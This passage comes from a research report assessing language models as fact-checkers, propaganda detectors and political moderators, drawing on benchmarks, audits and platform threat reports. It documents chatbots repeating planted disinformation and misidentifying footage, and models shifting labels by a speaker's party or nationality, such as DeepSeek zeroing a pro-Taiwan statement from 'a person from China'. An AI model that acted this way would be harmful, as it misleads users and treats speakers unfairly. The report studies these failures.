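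The scale accounts for some of the low scores. Macro F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so a model that calls a "Mostly false" claim "False" does no better than one that calls it "True". A model that was always exactly one step too harsh, except that it labeled "Pants on fire" claims "False" because no harsher label exists, would have an F1 of zero on these claims. If the top three labels were merged into "true" and the bottom three into "false", the same answers would be 85% accurate, because only the "Half true" claims would be misclassified.

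Earlier results show a similar gap. DeVerna and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues, GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims with two labels. With six labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on "True" claims to 47% on "Mostly true" ones. But choosing a neighboring label doesn't explain every error. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the 2025 test, labeled roughly 70% of all claims "Mostly false".

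Whether the fine scale is a fair test depends on how a platform uses the label. PolitiFact separates "False" from "Pants on fire" by whether the claim is ridiculous, and a platform that treats both alike doesn't need that distinction. The middle of the scale matters more, because a two-label system would count "Half true" as true and "Mostly false" as false. The team's prompt defines "Half true" as leaving out "important details" and "Mostly false" as ignoring "critical facts", and the post about the mayor who closed nine stations and opened eleven larger ones could fit either definition.

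### Matching a claim to an existing verdict

The models that scored around 0.90 had PolitiFact verdicts in their prompts, so their scores don't measure judgement. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. For each claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. A model could therefore answer correctly by finding the summary about the claim and copying its verdict. The top score, 0.92, came from GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries.

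DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. The experiment supports their claim about access, but it can't establish much about reasoning, because a model can copy a verdict without weighing any evidence. Repeating the test with the verdicts removed would have helped settle whether reasoning is also a major limit.

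The headline improvement of 233% is also easy to misread. It is the average relative rise in macro F1, so a model whose score goes from 0.27 to 0.90 has improved by 233%. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* instead describes it as a rise in accuracy.

Matching is still useful. Meta already copies fact-checkers' verdicts to millions of posts, which is a similar task. But the test made matching easier than it would be on a platform. The software searched using PolitiFact's own wording of the claim, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. People on social media reword claims, put them in pictures or leave them partly unstated. A new post can also closely resemble an old claim but differ in a detail that changes whether it is true. If a fact-checker rated "the mayor shut nine polling stations" false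 in 2022, a model that copies that label to a true post in 2026 will confidently call the post false and cite a real fact-check as support.

Performance also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 with six summaries, even though the right verdict was almost always in its prompt. GPT-4o mini, also a small model, scored 0.89. A platform that wants a model cheap enough to run on billions of posts would have to test the particular one it plans to use.

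### Judging claims with web search

Web search is a more realistic test because the model has to find its own documents. Search roughly tripled GPT-4o's score, to 0.76. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search, but it included a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, so it may hardly have used what it found.

Much of GPT-4o's gain probably came, again, from matching claims to existing fact-checks. In 46% of its answers, it linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was judging. The published scores combine those answers with others that relied on news reports or government data. The score of 0.76 therefore probably overstates how well GPT-4o would judge claims that no fact-checker has reviewed.

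*Althea* (2026), which presents a tool for AI-assisted fact-checking, compares several products on ten claims that fact-checkers had already examined. ChatGPT with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, got all ten right, Google's AI Mode got nine, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, got eight. These results suggest progress since GPT-4o, but the test was very small, and ordinary Google results were enough to settle eight of the claims.

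A larger test from August 2026 was also encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked popular chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The stories were already known to be false, so the result is better evidence of how well chatbots match claims to known falsehoods than of how well they judge new claims.

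The sources that the GPT search models cited leaned left, which raises a political problem as well. DeVerna and colleagues scored each cited website by who had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score, and they still leaned left when the team excluded PolitiFact. Most of the citations were to sites that NewsGuard considers highly reliable.

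A site's audience doesn't prove that its articles are biased, and the pattern could arise because reliable sites have more Democratic readers. But a Republican whose claim is labelled "false" based on such sources has an obvious reason to complain, whether or not the verdicts favour one side.

### When the documents are wrong

A model that relies on documents inherits their errors. In November 2026, Shah tested how badly this affects models' judgments, using 190 claims in each of four languages. Shah used a model to delete the sentences that gave away the verdict from each claim's fact-checking article, a step similar to the one missing from the PolitiFact experiment. Two small models from 2024 then judged the claims from the remaining text. The better one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 80.00% on the English claims.

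Shah then damaged the articles in several ways. Deleting some of the sentences most relevant to the claim lowered Llama's score to 55.79%. Altering details in the same share of those sentences lowered it to 22.11%, and heavier alteration lowered it to 16.84%. False details may lower the score more because they can lead a model to the opposite conclusion, rather than leave it unsure as missing evidence may.

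These percentages mostly measure how often the model answered "Refuted", because none of the claims was true and nearly all the English ones were false. A model that always gave that answer would have scored almost perfectly. Newer and larger models might detect more of the alterations. In one sense, a model that accepts altered evidence is following its instructions to judge from the documents provided. But anyone who can place a convincing false document where a platform's model will find it can still influence the label.

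Shah had two stronger models grade the reasoning behind each verdict. The grades fell more slowly than the accuracy did, so the explanations gave too little warning of the errors. Language also affected the results, even with undamaged articles. Llama scored 17.89% on the Romanian claims and 50.53% after Shah used a model to translate them into English.

Misleading documents are a problem on the open web. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots spread false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. According to The Decoder, chatbots stopped refusing once they could search the web, and began to repeat disinformation that people had planted there. The better results from August 2026 suggest that companies have since reduced the problem, though the two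 tests may not be directly comparable.

### How often do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Many people already ask chatbots whether claims are true. Renault and colleagues, in *Fact-checking using AI* (2026), counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, in *Asking Grok* (2026), found that 17.8% of the prompts in a large sample from spring 2025 asked Grok to verify something.

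To see how good the answers were, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate the same 188 posts. In the September 2026 version of the study, as reported by Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% of the time versus 59.3%). With so few posts, each figure could be several points too high or too low, so the gap between them means little.

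An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, shows how much such figures can change. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant difference. People still cite the older Grok figure, which should be given alongside the fact-checkers' own agreement rate.

If two fact-checkers give the same post different labels about two times in five, no model can match both on those posts, which limits any model's score. That limit can be higher than the 59.3% rate at which pairs of fact-checkers agree. For example, if two fact-checkers call a post false and a third calls it misleading, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a model that answers "false" matches two of the three people.

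If all three fact-checkers rated every post, a model that chose each post's most common label would agree with an individual fact-checker 73% to 80% of the time, depending on how often all three gave different answers. A company that reports 95% accuracy on political posts has therefore probably tested its model on clearer claims, with fewer labels, or against reference labels from a single source.

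How researchers count agreement also makes a large difference. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Wack and Warren checked Grok's verdicts from early 2026 against a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. These figures are higher at least partly because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Perplexity could not resolve.

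People can disagree often when they label a varied set of posts and still agree almost completely on the simple ones, such as those that give the date of an election. A platform could find its own limits by having several people label the same posts and comparing their answers for each kind of claim.

### Breaking news

The PolitiFact experiment did not test breaking news, for which a model may have nothing reliable to retrieve. Even when a search finds early reports, they are often wrong. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation, says in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that AI can help a great deal with often-repeated myths, but finds it troubling that people also seem to ask language models about unfolding events.

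In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims the reporters were checking. They asked just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors in the answers from the first five months.

Full Fact's list of chatbot errors has 33 entries from before publication, and 27 of them concern pictures or videos. Grok and ChatGPT both said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted as real a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The chatbots also made mistakes about plain political facts. For example, Grok denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from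 the 39 errors.

Once the articles were online, the models often corrected their answers, sometimes citing Full Fact. The other six errors on the list come from this second round. Two Gemini models still said a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

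OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the versions offered to developers rather than the apps that most people use, and two of the Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images or videos, which may explain some of the visual errors. Google said that when it entered the same claims on its Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already available.

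The newest model named in these tests is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the first half of 2026. Later models may search better and recognise more fake images.

Political claims are harder to judge during wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes large amounts of recycled footage and AI-generated footage of strikes in June 2025, when many users turned to Grok for help. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by the time of the war that began in February 2026, there was far more manipulated content and it spread much more widely.

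Speed adds to the risk because Grok answers when the least evidence is available. Wack and Warren found that it typically replied in about a minute. When a post that someone had asked Grok about also received a Community Note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

When news is breaking, the right answer is often "not enough information", and models are poor at identifying when to give it. In the runs with summaries, DeVerna and colleagues counted a model as right to abstain if the database search had missed the matching summary, and wrong to abstain if the search had found it. The search missed only about 3% of the time, but the models often gave a verdict without the relevant summary and declined to give one when they had it, so their abstentions had low precision and low recall. This measure is imperfect, because a model may be able to answer correctly without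 the summary, but a system for this use would need to abstain much more accurately.

Facts that change slowly can cause the same problem. In October 2025, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that a fifth of more than 3,000 AI answers about the news had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. A year later, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* described asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented old policies or figures as current. A model with last week's list of polling stations could label a true post about this week's closures as false.

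## Can language models recognise propaganda and political persuasion?

Propaganda can be true, so a platform can't rely on fact-checking to find it. Most researchers instead list rhetorical techniques that propagandists favour, such as insults and false choices, and ask a model to mark them in a text. Models find the most common techniques fairly well, but ordinary politicians use them too, so finding them doesn't prove that a text is propaganda.

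### Breaking propaganda into techniques

An older approach judged articles by their publisher. QProp, a 2019 collection of about 51,000 news articles, labels an article as propaganda if it came from a website that a media-rating service had flagged. Programs do extremely well on this test, and *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) cites a 2023 system that reached an F1 of 0.98. However, a program could get much of that score by learning the house style of a few websites, which would not help it classify a post from an unknown account.

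Also in 2019, another team divided propaganda into 18 techniques and had annotators mark the exact phrases that used them. SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language software, turned this into a competition in 2020, with 14 techniques and 536 news articles containing almost 9,000 marked passages. One part of the task was to find the passages, and the other was to name the technique in each passage that people had already marked. The best F1 for naming techniques was 0.62. Later SemEval competitions covered memes in 2021, with 22 techniques, and paragraphs of news in several languages in 2023, with 23 techniques.

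People find this hard too. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) quotes agreement figures for the original 2019 collection, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When annotators worked alone, their agreement on which phrases used which technique was between 0.24 and 0.28. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after a third annotator helped to reconcile their choices. As with fact-checks, such disagreement limits any model's score.

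### Recent scores

In October 2026, Creanga and colleagues published a comparison of 17 language models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, using the 2020 articles. They gave each model one whole article at a time and asked which of the 14 techniques appeared in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.64. Its recall was 0.78 and its precision 0.54, so nearly half the techniques it reported were ones the annotators had not marked.

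The scores varied enormously between techniques. These are the F1 scores of two of the models on six of the 14:

| Technique | What the writer does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Chooses words with strong emotional force | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Name calling | Gives the target an insulting or flattering label | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Flag-waving | Appeals to pride in a nation or group | 0.59 | 0.69 |
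| Appeal to fear | Builds support by spreading alarm about the alternative | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| False dilemma | Presents two options as if there were no others | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to join in because everyone else has | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The overall score of 0.64 pools all the decisions, so it mostly reflects performance on the common techniques. The paper also gives an average of 0.66 across techniques, but this doesn't match its table, where the 14 scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash average 0.52 and every other model does worse. The excellent result on loaded language is less impressive than it looks, because this is by far the most common technique. If nine articles in ten contained loaded language, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.95.

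Creanga and colleagues present their result as an advance on the 0.62 from 2020, but the two scores can't be used to measure how much models have improved. The programs in 2020 had to name the technique in a particular passage, whereas Creanga and colleagues' models only had to say whether it appeared somewhere in a long article.

Asking a model for its reasons sometimes made it less accurate. When GPT-4.1 had to explain each technique it reported, its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95 but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. It reported far too many techniques, so it missed very few, but most of its reports were wrong. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that also found models labelling text as propaganda when people did not.

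### Prompting or fine-tuning?

A platform can describe the labelling task to a model in a prompt, or it can fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, by Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, compares the two methods on ten datasets in five languages. The datasets cover partisan news, fake news, political leaning and harmful tweets, but not propaganda techniques. Fine-tuning did better in 28 of 33 comparisons. On political leaning, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.42 with simple prompts and 0.79 after fine-tuning.

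The best prompts were often codebooks, which contain definitions, rules and borderline examples, much like a platform's written policy. Codebooks helped with harmful tweets but generally lowered the scores on political leaning. Other changes to the prompt had erratic effects. On one set of partisan articles, Llama's F1 fell from 0.75 with one example in the prompt to 0.59 with ten. Replacing a general instruction about fake news with an expert's definition lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on Spanish articles by 0.275. Maggini and colleagues suspect that the expert's definition clashed with the one the model had learned in training. A platform could likewise get worse results after improving the wording of a policy.

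The team prompted only small downloadable models from 2024, and the advantage of fine-tuning may shrink as the prompted model gets larger. In the propaganda test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt scored 0.636, while a far smaller model that Creanga and colleagues had fine-tuned, DeBERTa V3, scored 0.632. A platform with a stable rule and thousands of good labels might still prefer the small model because it is cheap to run. That approach is less suited to propaganda, because the training articles date from 2017 to 2019 and campaigns constantly change their subjects and style.

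### Labelling election posts

News articles are long and edited, unlike most of what a platform has to judge. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected 97,696 posts from X that contained the words "election" and "2024". They had six models label the posts for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The models were two versions each of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, and the newest was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any of these labels can apply to a post whether or not it is true.

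The researchers also paid crowd workers to label 1,000 of the posts and took the majority view as the reference label. On average, panels of three models found 85% of the posts that the workers called speculation, 81% of the conspiracy posts and 62% of the sensationalist ones. These are recall figures, which do not count false positives. The workers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring 0.15 for speculation on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another much more, but this may simply be because they share the same tendencies.

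In the final dataset, about 60% of the posts carry at least one label. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that potentially harmful content is widespread, but it seems at least as likely that the labels are too broad. The prompt describes speculation as unverified claims spread "for political advantage" and "driven by partisan interests", which covers much of what people write during an election. Applying that label also requires judging motives, which a post doesn't show. The share of posts labelled as speculation also varied widely by model, from 33% to 59%.

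None of these three comparisons includes a model released after mid-2025, and newer models may be much better at recognising false dilemmas and bandwagon appeals. But even labelling every technique correctly would not distinguish a campaign speech from a covert operation.

### A speech and a covert post

Suppose the mayor's rival in the city election from earlier says this at a rally:

> This city is our home, and the mayor's cronies have gutted the east side. If they win again, your clinic could be next. On Tuesday we take our city back or we watch it die. The whole east side is standing up. Stand with us.

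The same evening, an account called Eastside Mum posts this:

> Proud east-sider, born and raised. The leeches at City Hall have butchered our neighbourhood, and they'll come for our schools next. Either we throw them out on Tuesday or there'll be nothing left to save. Everyone on my street is voting for change. Join us!

A careful annotator could mark them as follows:

| Technique | Candidate's speech | Covert post |
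|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | "This city is our home" | "Proud east-sider, born and raised" |
| Name calling | "the mayor's cronies" | "The leeches at City Hall" |
| Loaded language | "gutted" | "butchered" |
| Appeal to fear | "your clinic could be next" | "they'll come for our schools next" |
| False dilemma | "we take our city back or we watch it die" | "Either we throw them out on Tuesday or there'll be nothing left to save" |
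| Bandwagon | "The whole east side is standing up" | "Everyone on my street is voting for change" |

Both texts use six of the 14 techniques, once each. The speech is ordinary campaigning, and everyone at the rally knows the speaker wants their votes. Eastside Mum is a contractor in another country who runs forty such accounts for a client and has never visited the city.

A model can't tell from the text who paid for the post, whether the other 39 accounts are posting something similar, or whether the contractor believes it. "Born and raised" is a lie, but a model would need information about the account to find that out. A real mother on the east side could sincerely have written the same post.

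The contractor can also drop the techniques. "I read both candidates' budgets, and the challenger's does more for the east side" contains none of them and might persuade more people. A detector that relies on rhetoric would miss this version and flag the candidate's speech.

### False alarms in the data

Jose and colleagues found a similar confusion in March 2026. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to separate propaganda from other news, and it reached an F1 of 0.98 on test articles. They then had three chat models write articles, some in a propagandistic style and some not, and ran the detector on those articles.

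Llama 3.1 wrote 553 articles when told to avoid propaganda, and the detector flagged 80 of them (14%). The flagged articles contained 2.6 techniques on average and the others 2.2, a small but statistically significant difference. The detector also flagged 49 of 200 articles by Mistral Small 3. These contained more techniques than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's articles averaged only 1.2 techniques, and the detector flagged none of them.

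The pattern is consistent with rhetoric causing false positives, but the evidence is modest. Articles counted as non-propaganda if Llama had been instructed to write them that way, and some may have contained propaganda anyway. In a separate check of 200 Llama articles, human annotators agreed with the detector on 183. The program that counted techniques was also trained on some of the same articles as the detector, so the two were likely to react to similar wording.

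The program that looked for propaganda techniques could recognise emotional and patriotic words, but it had no good way to tell how they were being used. For example, it marked a message about "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators can make more progress by separating evidence about the actor (who is behind the accounts), the behaviour (how the accounts operate) and the content (what they post). A language model that is given posts one at a time receives only the content.

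Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows the value of evidence other than the content of posts. The company bans networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, whatever they post. It calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

One of the networks that Meta removed came from Russia and targeted Hungary before its 2026 election. It had only six Facebook accounts and four Pages, but about 15,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The content attacked Tisza, an opposition party, as plenty of real Hungarians were doing, but the behaviour was much stranger. Fake accounts ran Pages that posed as local media, and proxy servers hid where the operators were. Some of the Pages had published legitimate news months earlier and then gone quiet. Just before the campaign began, the operators revived them and renamed them all at once. They also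 ran political ads without declaring them as such. Meta's investigators found links to people in Russia.

Independent local news outlets don't normally all change their names at once, although a single newspaper can change its name and many honest people use proxy servers. Meta doesn't say which of these signs it noticed first, only that it identified the operations in the report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

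Meta began investigating another Russian network after receiving information from OpenAI. The network had invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, with a "Sovereignty Index", research papers by fictitious authors and AI-generated videos of nonexistent analysts. Writing in that academic style probably contains few of the techniques on the SemEval list. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind false journalists and a think tank. An AI company can sometimes see operators preparing their material before a platform sees anything suspicious.

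Some covert campaigns promote other people's articles instead of writing their own. ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, used fake accounts to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president. Because the deception was in the promotion, labelling the articles as propaganda would be unfair to the journalists and to everyone who shared them for ordinary reasons.

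A rule about behaviour also lets a platform act without taking sides. Meta removed a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. Some of the network's accounts had posted identical text in very quick succession. Meta could remove both this network and the Russian ones without deciding who was right about the war.

### The limits of behavioural evidence

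Meta maintains that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI, which every network in its report did to some extent. But the report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it can't show how many went undetected. AI could also make some behavioural signals harder to detect. An Israeli influence-for-hire operation with more than 1,000 Instagram accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each conversation, which avoids the repetition of identical posts that can give an operation away. Meta found that operation anyway, but a more careful one might last longer.

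Genuine campaigners can coordinate their posts too. If three hundred volunteers paste the same message on a Saturday morning, they will produce a burst of identical posts from accounts that all follow the same candidate. Unlike the members of a covert network, these volunteers are who they say they are, but it usually takes an investigation to establish that. The No Kings suspension, which Meta blamed on a system that detects rapid posting, shows that software acting on a behavioural signal alone can penalise genuine campaigners.

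Tips from outsiders need checking as well. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe* describes a list supplied by a government. Taiwan has good reason to look for Chinese operations before an election, but any government that can get accounts removed could be tempted to include domestic critics. The platform therefore needs its own evidence that the accounts are fake.

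Language models can still help with parts of this work. Meta built a system to find links that a terrorist group was hiding in comments, and a language model does the first analysis of each link. The system has detected more than 100 web addresses, which appeared in over 10,000 comments and shares. Meta reports 100% precision but does not report recall. Specialists designed the system for one group and one method of distribution, which is a much narrower task than recognising propaganda in general.

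### Should platforms label manipulative persuasion?

Some manipulation uses no false claims or fake accounts, but a platform could still label it. A model would check every political post, true or false, for devices such as false dilemmas and scare tactics, and the platform would attach a notice such as "This post uses an appeal to fear". Cost is no obstacle, since GPT-4o mini labelled 1,000 posts for nine cents in the test by Wang and colleagues, compared with an estimated $130 for a single crowd worker.

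There is a good case for labelling manipulative techniques. Manipulation can harm people even when every fact is right, because it gets them to decide without thinking. Fact-checkers can do nothing about a post that is misleading only in its emphasis. A technique label also seems to avoid the need for a trusted authority, since the platform can point to the phrase and let readers judge. And it needs no documents to check against, so it could work in the first hour after an attack or a disputed vote count, when verdicts about truth are least reliable.

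A persuasion technique is often manipulative only if the facts don't support it. "Your clinic could be next" is a fair warning if the mayor's draft budget closes the clinic, but a scare story if nobody has proposed closing it. An either-or choice is false if there are other options, but in a two-candidate election there may not be any. "Massacre" is a loaded word, but it is sometimes accurate. To tell manipulation from justified alarm, a model needs the same evidence as a fact-checker, so its labels can't really be independent of whether the claims are true. A platform could name the technique without judging it, but many readers would probably still take the notice as an accusation.

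The free-expression objection goes further, because people are entitled to be angry and to try to frighten each other about what a government might do. Movements to abolish slavery or win the vote relied on emotional language, often against opponents who sounded reasonable. A platform that marked such language as suspect would favour people who are content with the status quo and people who can pay a consultant to write calmly. If around 60% of election posts qualified for a label, the platform would have to either label most of the debate or choose which posts to label. Making that choice would give the platform, and any government able to pressure it, a great deal of influence over political argument.

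It is also unclear how much harm the labels would prevent. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) points out that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. The fake Burke Institute had only about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. A rule that burdens millions of sincere speakers needs stronger evidence that it would help.

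The objection is much weaker if readers choose the tool themselves. Someone reading a campaign leaflet could ask a model to highlight its rhetorical devices, as a teacher might with a class. The model would still mark some harmless phrases, but this wouldn't reduce the leaflet's audience, and the reader could ignore the marks or turn them off.

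## Do the labels treat political sides equally?

Suppose that during the city election, a platform flags many more posts by the challenger's supporters than by the mayor's, and the challenger calls this bias. That could mean any of three things.

A moderation rule may favour one political side. If it bans false claims that ineligible people are voting but allows false claims that officials are turning eligible people away, most of the posts labelled under it will come from whichever side worries more about fraud. A model that applied the rule perfectly would still treat the sides unequally. To find this bias, someone has to compare the rule with the false claims each side makes.

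The model may also make more mistakes against one side, for instance by flagging an exaggeration from a challenger's supporter but not the same one from a mayor's supporter. Experiments are good at detecting this because researchers can change only the supposed author of a post.

Or the challenger's supporters may simply break the rule more often, in which case a fair system would flag them more.

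### Changing only the speaker

In an early experiment, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They asked four models whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration, first without a party name and then under the names of the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party.

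The Freedom Party's name raised the models' share of "negative" labels by 17.2 percentage points, and the Greens' name raised their share of "positive" labels by 13.9. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier study, and only those two parties' names affected their labels. The models' labels were also affected by the names of the two parties in the centre. In a calculation that treats both groups alike, the Greens' name raised "positive" labels by 22 points among the people and 45.6 among the models. The 13.9 figure comes from a more cautious calculation and can't be compared with the 22. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

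A "negative" label in this experiment is not an accusation. A party's name is also a reasonable clue to what a vague sentence means. For example, "modern and objective" probably means something different coming from the Freedom Party than from the Greens. The experiment shows that the models used party names, but not that the names made their labels worse.

Uneven labels are harder to blame on vague wording when a text argues openly for a position. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how far four models agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 subjects when given different information about the author. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the same texts to "a person from China" lowered agreement, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where it fell by about 6 points overall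 and 24 points on international politics.

In one case, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's score for an argument for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

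Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and mark down a text that doesn't fit. They don't think the models are biased against Chinese people in general. A moderation model that did this would most harm dissidents, and an average for all Chinese users would understate that harm.

Politicians' names also affect a model's responses. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and showed each post to a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, under each of the three names and with no name. The model played hundreds of invented citizens and reported whether each would support the post. On a scale from −1 to +1, naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10. Naming Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right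 party Vox, lowered it by 0.19.

The model was imitating an audience, not a moderator, so the larger penalty may only reflect Abascal's unpopularity. The citizens it simulated ranked the three leaders in the same order as real Spaniards on the left, centre and right. The match was best with surveys from before the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so a moderation model could also judge politicians by reputations that are years out of date. Yeste and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues in which models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones when only the name changed.

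Unlike these experiments, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) had models judge whether claims were true. In a side experiment, AlDahoul and Zaki added "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to the profiles of people posting 552 politically neutral claims. They compared models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This training moved two models towards doubting Republicans more and a third towards doubting Democrats more. The largest shift was about 2.5 percentage points on a claim the model was unsure about, far smaller than the effects in the Austrian experiment.

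In October 2026, they also tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, but varied only the poster's job. None was more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs. That is encouraging, but the test did not measure how these models react to a political party.

### When the speaker is relevant

It is sometimes reasonable to consider who is making a claim. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source is itself a debatable policy, because people often can't check a claim directly and have to judge it as testimony. For example, a conservative think tank that argues for a carbon tax is going against its expected interests, which gives readers a reason to take the argument more seriously.

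Who is speaking matters in moderation when a rule depends on intent, and sometimes when nobody can check a claim. If someone writes "They turned me away at Oak Street this morning" and no record exists, whether that person lives in the city is relevant.

Loi criticises models for using this kind of evidence inconsistently. In a small audit, an unexpected author raised Claude Sonnet 4's rating of one argument but lowered its rating of another. An argument for reforming Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets, because the change of mind seemed to lend it credibility. In another conversation, an argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to a Social Democrat, because it didn't fit her party's usual position.

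A larger test, which Loi registered in advance, included newer models. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American antiwar group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 with CODEPINK as the source and 0.721 with the College Republicans. Sol therefore didn't favor the College Republicans in general, and the large gap appeared only with the argument that few people would expect from CODEPINK. Because the test had no version without a source, it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the score or naming the College Republicans raised it. GPT-4o showed much less of this pattern than several newer models did, which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

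Loi would judge the reliability of the source separately from the quality of the argument. A platform can do something similar by listing the facts about an account that are allowed to affect a label. The list could include an official role in any campaign and membership of a network of fake accounts, but it would leave out party. A record of false posts is relevant evidence but a harder case, because if earlier labels were unfair to one side, a model that counts them against the poster will carry that unfairness into new labels.

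### Political personas

Describing the moderator in a prompt can affect a model's labels as much as describing the speaker. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues at the University of Queensland studied how giving a model a political persona affects its moderation. They had six models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 fictional people. For each model, they kept 400 personas with extreme answers and asked the model to identify hateful content while playing each one.

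Accuracy on general hate speech barely moved. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. The team then used 688 posts that abused political groups, all of them hateful according to the reference labels. These are the shares that the same model flagged:

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
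| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
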